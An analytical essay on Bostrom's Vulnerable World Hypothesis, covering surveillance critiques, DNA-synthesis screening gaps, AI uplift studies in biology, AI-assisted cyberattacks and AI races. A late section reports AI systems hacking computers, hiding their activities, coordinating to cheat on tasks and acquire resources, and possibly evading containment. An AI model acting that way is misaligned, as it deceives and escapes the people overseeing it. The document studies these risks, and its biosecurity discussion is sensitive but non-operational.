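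Piper thought Bostrom was too optimistic about universal surveillance. She argued that it would not stop authorities from punishing some people and overlooking others who do the same thing, and that it would not help people whose governments had made legitimate conduct a crime.

Bostrom partly answers Piper's objection by saying that the hypothesis supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as blowing up a city. It gives no reason to spy on dissidents or enforce a law that half the country opposes. But her concern is what a government could do with the system once it exists, and a camera that can catch someone building a bomb can also record a banned prayer meeting. Bostrom also suggests that ordinary policing would cover the system's cost, which makes it harder to believe that officials would keep to the original purpose.

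Total surveillance could easily make selective enforcement worse. Most people occasionally break minor rules, and officials could choose which recorded violations to punish. Encryption and blurring wouldn't prevent this, since the people entitled to see the record would be the ones abusing it. The supervision of officers that Bostrom proposes might prevent it, if the supervisors were independent and the laws were fair. Piper's objection stands, although someone who thought the only alternative was devastation could accept it and still support the surveillance.

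Ćirković adds that surveillance might produce more of the people it is meant to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He hypothesizes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. If so, policing that gradually became more totalitarian would create new enemies, whose existence would justify still more policing. He recommends research on deradicalization and policies that limit totalitarian movements.

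A novel can make this believable but can't show how common it is, and Ćirković gives no estimate. Aum Shinrikyo recruited in democratic Japan, so life under a totalitarian state is not a requirement. Bostrom's arithmetic also makes the vicious circle less alarming where everyone has access to the weapon. If halving the residual removes only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk, doubling it should add only about as much. The effect would be far more serious for a weapon that few people could use, because each new enemy with access would add substantially to the risk.

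### Hanson and the single point of failure

Piper cited Hanson's concern that a stronger global authority could create a single point of failure and reduce competition between political systems. Countries now make different mistakes, and people can compare the results or sometimes leave. Under one authority, a mistake could affect everyone, and there might be no better-run country to learn from.

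Neither argument appears in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the Hanson post that Vox quoted. Hanson mentions there that he had described some neglected downsides of governance in two other recent posts, so Piper may have taken the argument from one of those. In the quoted post, he complains that Bostrom looks for new advantages of governance without looking equally hard for new disadvantages. He borrows the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that rules made for extreme situations often work badly in ordinary ones. He thinks it may be very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more governance against one that calls for less. He also worries that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and gives the policy response to nanotechnology as an example.

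Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, because he has never seen a data series showing it. He quotes Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's, who had compared weapons by their theoretical lethality. Lethality rose enormously up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. One of Hanson's readers objected that a thief doesn't pay what a weapon cost to build. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that small groups are becoming more destructive. Past data can't refute a hypothesis about future inventions, but they do weaken the case for hurrying.

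Bostrom's published paper describes the single-point-of-failure problem in almost the same words as Piper. He warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way. Bostrom therefore acknowledges the danger Hanson and Piper raise, at least in the final version, but he doesn't try to weigh it.

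The risk of tyranny might matter a great deal under Bostrom's own definitions. A catastrophe that killed 15 per cent of humanity would count as devastation, but the survivors could rebuild. A permanent world tyranny could ruin humanity's future for good, which Bostrom would call an existential catastrophe. Surveillance and global governance that reduced the risk of devastation but increased the risk of tyranny could easily do more harm than good, even if tyranny was much less likely. On the other hand, a reader of Hanson's blog argued that war between states is the main cause of mass death and that ending it requires world government. Whether these measures would make people safer depends on the relative size of the two risks, which neither Bostrom nor Hanson estimates.

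### Should anyone build it in advance?

Bostrom thinks that if we wait for a real black ball before building the Panopticon, it may be too late. The system would take many years to build, but a blogger might work out within a week how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. International agreement could be slower still. During the Cold War, both sides knew they might be annihilated, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom puts the cost of the world's nuclear arms at well over $10 trillion. He does acknowledge the success of the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

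Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance system early and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", since a future government would only have to switch the system on. He quotes a 2013 warning that compulsory cameras in homes would be hard to remove and dangerous in the wrong hands, even if officials had used them properly for years. Safeguards could include requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates and giving each official only the information the job requires. Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the danger of totalitarianism by preempting a worse one begun in a panic.

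This last argument is plausible, since governments seize powers in emergencies. But it works only if the careful project would prevent the reckless one, and a frightened government might take over the careful project's equipment. The safeguard also conflicts with the reason for building early, because if the authorities may have only hours to switch the system on, they will want as few people as possible to be able to refuse. And if one superpower is running it for the whole world, it's hard to see who the independent parties would be.

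### Did Bostrom call for mass surveillance?

A reader of the 2018 draft predicted that the press would report the Panopticon as a recommendation, and suggested making the section on it duller. In April 2019, Futurism published an article titled "Professor: Total surveillance is the only way to save humanity". The Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell* was a little more careful, writing in its headline that mass surveillance "could save us from extinction". RealClearBooks' *Technology That Could End Humanity—and How to Stop It* (2019), which carries the start of a WIRED interview, opens with Bostrom's worry that civilization may not always stay one step ahead of its problems. Piper's article was fairer than the Futurism headline because she presented surveillance as one possible solution and explained what might be wrong with it.

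Effective altruists later argued about the same point on an online forum. Some critics had written that Bostrom argues that extreme surveillance is needed. His defenders replied that he says only what would be necessary if the hypothesis were true, and that he discusses the dangers at length. One of the critics answered that his intentions mattered less than how people would read him. He had published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and had talked about turnkey totalitarianism in popular interviews. Another participant thought six sentences on the dangers were far too few for a policy paper and wanted some history of real totalitarian surveillance. The paper does lack that history, and its main paragraph on the dangers is six sentences long, but it also discusses turnkey totalitarianism and safeguards later on.

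In a related exchange, Tabarrok said that Bostrom is recommending more surveillance and global governance "on the margin", or a bit more than there is now. Bostrom does write that his argument should make people *more favourable* to such policies than they would otherwise be, roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true. But a bit more surveillance may provide much less than a proportional share of the protection that full surveillance would. If a single attacker could cause a catastrophe, partial surveillance would stop too few attackers to prevent one, while still carrying many of the political dangers of full surveillance.

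Bostrom gives no overall verdict. He calls his argument a *pro tanto* reason, one that other reasons may outweigh, and he suggests starting with narrower measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. Futurism's headline wrongly left out the "if". His defenders go too far when they treat his whole argument as hypothetical, because he also advises anyone with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental change may be the only general protection. Ćirković argues in his defence that the measures increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat. That would be true of a system built in response to a known danger, but a turnkey system would have to exist before anyone knew how large the danger was.

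## How far does the argument apply to AI and biotechnology?

Bostrom designed most of his narrower measures for biotechnology, his main example of a field where one discovery could suddenly let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people. His paper discusses AI in other roles, including as something states might fight over and as a tool for surveillance. The abstract of Piper's 2018 article mentions neither technology. She has since written about both, mostly about how biology could make destruction easier and about the companies building AI.

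### Five people and a year

Bostrom compares two projects of equal difficulty, each taking five semi-skilled people a year. In "moderately easy nukes", they build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. In "moderately easy bio-doom", they produce a biological agent that could kill billions after release at a single point. Bostrom thinks the bomb might not make the world vulnerable, because most cities would probably escape. The agent would probably destroy civilization within a few years.

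If one person in a million were willing, as he guesses, there would be 8,000 such people. Suppose they all found one another and formed 1,600 teams, each building one bomb a year. If each bomb killed 50,000 people, a year's bombs would kill 80 million, roughly the death toll of the Second World War but only a fifteenth of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. With the germ, one success would be enough to reach that threshold, so the police would have to stop all 1,600 teams.

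No known germ fits this description. In *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, an interview from the early 2020s, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt said that at least 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from scratch, but that nobody knew of a virus that would start a new pandemic if released. He thought that if scientists identified such a virus and published the finding, the chance of somebody releasing it would be 0.5 to 3 per cent a year. Over 50 years, the chance of a release would be 22 to 78 per cent.

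These are guesses, as Esvelt more or less admits. He knows of only one person in history who would definitely have done it, Seiichi Endo, the virologist in the Aum Shinrikyo cult. At Bostrom's rate of one in a million, the chance that a group of 30,000 specialists includes a willing attacker is only about 3 per cent. Popular Science's *It's easier than ever to make DNA from scratch* quotes an expert who reviewed Esvelt's 2021 testimony to Congress and called it "unbelievably exaggerated".

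Many of the pandemics Esvelt worries about would also fall short of Bostrom's threshold. A virus that infected everyone on Earth would have to kill 15 per cent of them to meet the threshold through deaths alone, and Esvelt puts the lethality of COVID-19 below 1 per cent. Meeting it would therefore take a pandemic much worse than COVID-19, though a milder one could still kill millions.

Individuals aren't the only danger in biology. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House response to COVID, worries most about an accidental release from a deliberate programme, according to Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026). If rivalry between states drove such a programme, the risk would be closer to Bostrom's Type-2a than to Type-1, and watching ordinary citizens would do little to prevent it.

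### Who gets to make DNA?

Bostrom would have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. He would also discourage amateur genetic engineering, perhaps by requiring licences, since he doubts that glow-in-the-dark house plants are worth the risk. Some laboratories would check the backgrounds of their staff and monitor them at work. These measures are far less intrusive than the Panopticon, but they can work only while an attacker needs something scarce.

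Made-to-order DNA might be that scarce thing. Esvelt says the other supplies for assembling a virus are too common in medical research to control. In a February 2020 Vox article, *The next deadly pathogen could come from a rogue scientist*, Piper explained that cheap DNA "printing" had become widely available and that gaps in screening could let deadly pathogens out. Screening means checking each order for dangerous sequences, and ideally checking the customer too.

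Screening of synthetic DNA had large gaps. Esvelt said that the leading companies claimed to screen about 80 per cent of the world's supply. But Miller (2026) recounts in *AI Bioweapons* that when MIT researchers ordered 1918 influenza virus DNA from 38 companies in 2023, 36 shipped it. That test doesn't measure screening in 2026. The two figures are compatible, because one is a share of all the DNA sold and the other is a count of companies, and a company can screen an order and still miss the danger. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says it had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to a coworking office without being asked any questions. The fragment can't infect anyone, but the company evidently didn't check its customer carefully.

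DNA synthesis is also moving away from Bostrom's model of a few monitored suppliers. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that companies now sell "benchtop" synthesizers that let laboratories print their own DNA. It adds that typical screening produces many false alarms, which experts must review at some expense. Bostrom had noticed related weaknesses in the existing rules for laboratories. Without global coordination, a bad actor can look for the country with the laxest rules. Regulators also still focused on samples of germs when information and technology were becoming the greater worry.

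Esvelt's own screening system, SecureDNA, tries to limit false alarms while keeping dangerous information private. It looks for exact fragments of hazardous sequences, plus variants that would work equally well, and discards any fragment that also occurs in something harmless. A scientist who has thought of a new danger can tell a curator privately, and the curator adds it to the database along with decoys. Companies can then refuse an order without anyone publishing a list of the worst viruses. This partly addresses the problem that identifying black balls would help people who want to use them.

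Esvelt would also ban the experiments that show whether a virus could cause a pandemic, under something like a nuclear test-ban treaty. His argument is a good quantitative example of differential technological development. He estimates that for every virus that causes a pandemic, nature contains at least a hundred that could. Identifying one of them, and perfectly preventing its natural spread, would therefore avert about a hundredth of a pandemic. If publishing the finding created a 1 per cent chance of deliberate release each year, it would be expected to cause one pandemic over a century. The annual chance would have to be only 0.01 per cent for the research to prevent as many pandemics as it caused. The calculation assumes that finding the virus early doesn't help anyone make a vaccine, which the research's supporters dispute.

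Esvelt thinks all such restrictions only buy time. For lasting protection he looks to equipment that works against almost any germ, such as 30 million protective suits for the people who keep food, water and power flowing. He also wants germicidal lamps indoors, which he says could remove 99 per cent of airborne germs within five minutes, though the safety studies were preliminary. Unlike a vaccine, the lamps could be installed before anyone knew which germ was coming. If enough buildings had them before the germ in "moderately easy bio-doom" spread, it might no longer be a black ball, and people would not have to wear cameras to prevent it. In September 2026, Guerra was still urging governments to build a layered system of defence (*Newly created viruses are a warning*, 2026).

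### Does AI help beginners?

The fear that AI could help people find or use other dangerous technologies has become one of the most common worries about AI since Bostrom's 2019 paper, which doesn't discuss it. Piper reported an early version of this worry for Vox. According to MIT News, her article said Esvelt and his students had found that language models could make it easier to create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The finding came from a classroom exercise with no comparison group using only ordinary internet searches, so the exercise couldn't show how much difference the models made.

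The *Virology Capabilities Test*, from 2025, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 per cent on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent. Models have improved since, and Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, cite a more recent evaluation in which AI again outperformed experts at troubleshooting.

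But doing laboratory work takes more than answering questions about it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomized trial that the research organization Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 novices laboratory tasks of the kind needed for working with viruses. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference of one person. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

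The trial's results are consistent with AI slightly reducing a beginner's chance of success or more than doubling it. Even the middle estimate, a 1.4-fold increase, could matter a lot for a long project. If AI had that effect at each of five successive steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all five by more than five. The completion figures show no sign of this, but nine successful people are too few to rule it out. The trial gives reason to doubt that AI models' high test scores translate directly into practical skill for the people using them. However, it tested models from mid-2025, and those of December 2026 are far more capable, so it is a poor guide to what a beginner could do today.

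If AI did spread the necessary skill, it would raise the share of people with access, the number that matters most in Bostrom's argument. If three million people could do what Esvelt's 30,000 could, and one person in a million were willing, the expected number of willing people with the skill would rise from 0.03 to 3, and the chance of at least one from about 3 per cent to 95 per cent. They would still need equipment and DNA, so screening matters more as advice becomes easier to get.

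AI could also help experts invent something new. Guerra's warning followed an experiment in which scientists used AI to produce new viruses. A new virus needn't be dangerous, but the ability to design viruses undermines any screening system that compares orders with known viruses. Scharfman and Strahle add that software improves much faster than anyone can build physical defences, so AI will tend to favour the attacker. That seems right for lamps and protective suits, but less so for screening, which is itself software.

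There is some evidence that people have tried to get such help. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. That is worrying, but it doesn't establish that the users wanted to start a pandemic. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude everywhere, so a scientist in an excluded country might hide their location just to use it.

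### Cyberattacks as a test case

AI-assisted hacking partly tests the Type-1 argument, because the tools are already cheap and many people are willing to use them. Bostrom mentions hackers in a note. Some shut down a city's services for ransom, and others act from ideology or curiosity. He imagines people using easily made nuclear weapons for similar reasons. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that by March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, with the hacking ability of a nation state.

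The cyberattacks happened but were not devastating. Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, write of a "wave of cyberattacks", but even a large wave could fall far short of Bostrom's threshold. Halving world GDP for more than a decade would mean losing some $57 trillion a year. If each successful attack did $10 million of damage, that would take nearly six million of them a year. An attack that brought down a power grid for months could do much more damage, so far fewer such attacks would be needed.

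The wave of attacks fits one part of Bostrom's argument, that some people will use an easy means of attack even if they risk prison. The harm so far is on the scale of the moderately harmful technologies he calls gray balls. Good security can stop many attacks, but Bostrom's hypothesis is about what happens by default, and plenty of organizations neglect their security.

Defenses can also spread faster in software than in biology. Once someone writes a patch, millions of computers can receive it within hours, whereas a vaccine has to be manufactured and people have to agree to take it. Defenders can also use a dangerous capability before attackers do. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis.

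Ransomware attacks show that deterrence is weak against ordinary criminals, but they are weak evidence of how many people want to kill billions. Smith and Naam go too far when they conclude from the attacks that there is no shortage of people who would tell AI to create extremely deadly pathogens. An extortionist needs victims who are alive and able to pay, and most hackers presumably want to live in a functioning world. Bostrom says in the same note that far fewer people would use nuclear weapons than commit malicious hacking.

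### Races, first strikes and police

Bostrom's main concern about AI as a weapon is that it could give states a reason to strike first. He lists AI among several possible sources of a new "safe first strike", along with biological weapons and swarms of killer drones. He also notes that advances in AI, remote sensing and drones were already threatening nuclear deterrence, particularly for countries with small arsenals, because they could help an enemy find and destroy the weapons meant for retaliation.

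A race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be dangerous even if nobody wanted a war. In another note, Bostrom imagines a leading developer who must either launch a system before it's safe or give up the lead to somebody willing to take greater risks. Suppose the leader thinks that launching now would carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that a launch by its rival would carry a 20 per cent risk. Waiting would reduce the leader's own risk to 1 per cent, but the rival would launch first. Even a developer who cared only about humanity would then launch now, although everyone would be safer if both waited. Any company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use the same reasoning to justify launching early.

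In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026), Piper argues that two such competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, intend to hand most of the work of developing AI to AI itself, which will leave people reading reports they can't properly check. OpenAI had said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Piper thinks both companies will run far more AI researchers than people have the attention to monitor, and that the public would try to stop the companies if it understood the plan.

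Piper proposes regulating AI companies, a much narrower remedy than the surveillance she doubted in 2018, and one that suits the problem better. She says training a large new model plausibly costs a billion dollars, so few organizations can do it, and inspectors would have to watch a small number of data centres instead of eight billion people. Expensive computing is a bottleneck, as fissile material is for nuclear weapons. It limits who can build the most advanced AI, but it would do little good after a theft, because a finished model is easy to copy.

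Regulation within one country might also leave a foreign rival free to continue. Bostrom would say this calls for global governance. An agreement among a few states with large data centres is at least easier to imagine than one that every country must join, which he thinks a sufficiently deadly germ would require.

AI would also make the Panopticon affordable, and Bostrom recognizes a danger in this. A ruler with an AI police force and robot workers would no longer need the people's cooperation, and might be able to kill a large part of the population without facing a revolt or an economic collapse. Bostrom classifies this as a special case of Type-2a. He thinks the same technology would often weaken the motive for killing, since the ruler could keep power without it and would have plenty of wealth to share. This offers no reassurance about a ruler who would kill out of hatred rather than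 greed.

### An AI with aims of its own

Bostrom's scheme is about what people would do with a technology. Its semi-anarchic default condition includes a "recognizably human" range of motives, which doesn't describe an AI pursuing aims that nobody gave it. Such AI was no longer hypothetical by 2026. Piper mentions a large cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and says that AI systems sometimes hack computers or hide their activities without being asked to. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe groups of AI agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

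A catastrophe caused by such an AI could be Type-0 if its developers faced no competition but misjudged the danger. It would be Type-2a if rivalry pushed them to take a risk they recognized. Both labels describe the decision to build or release the AI and cover little of what it does afterwards. Unlike a strangelet, an AI might look for a way around the people trying to contain it.

The arithmetic of the apocalyptic residual also doesn't work for copies of an AI model, because it treats people as more or less independent and the copies are not. If the model behaves safely in some situation, nearly all the copies probably will, and if it doesn't, they may all fail together. The number of copies could therefore matter much less than whether the developers had made a mistake in training the model.

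Bostrom's remedies would need changes too. Freedom tags monitor what people do, and AI does most of the monitoring. If AI is the danger, the Panopticon depends on the technology it is meant to guard against. Piper has a similar worry about companies relying on AI to explain what other AI is doing in their data centres. Preventive policing could still stop people from helping a rogue system, but stopping the system itself would require control over computers and a reliable way to test AI before using it.

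### Bostrom on AI since 2019

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom explores one way to govern artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. Private companies would develop it under government rules, and people and countries everywhere could buy shares. Wider ownership would spread the profits and might give other countries less reason to start a rival project. This is much less drastic than a world authority that can overrule any state. But it covers only AI, and shareholders in an AI company can't stop somebody from releasing a virus, so it doesn't replace the remedies in his 2019 paper.

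*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) looks more like a change of mind. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. He concludes that people could often reasonably accept even a high risk of catastrophe. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. In 2019, by contrast, he supposed that the Manhattan Project's leaders would want to wait at least ten years if they found a 1 per cent risk of igniting the atmosphere, and added in a note, "why not permanently".

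The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Superintelligence might lengthen people's lives, unlike an atomic bomb. The 2026 paper also deliberately considers only the interests of people already alive, leaving out the future generations who would lose most from extinction. Bostrom had already acknowledged this argument in the 2019 paper, in a note on what he called the "bleeding world hypothesis". He wrote that delay is bad from the standpoint of anyone who cares about existing people, since they are steadily dying of old age.

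Bostrom's emphasis has changed. In 2019 he wrote mainly about the danger of continuing to invent, and in 2026 he gave much more weight to what would be lost by stopping. But a pause just before the end would require the leading developer to wait when it had the most to gain, and its rivals to refrain from using the time to overtake it. Bostrom had explained why developers might not wait in his earlier note on the AI race.
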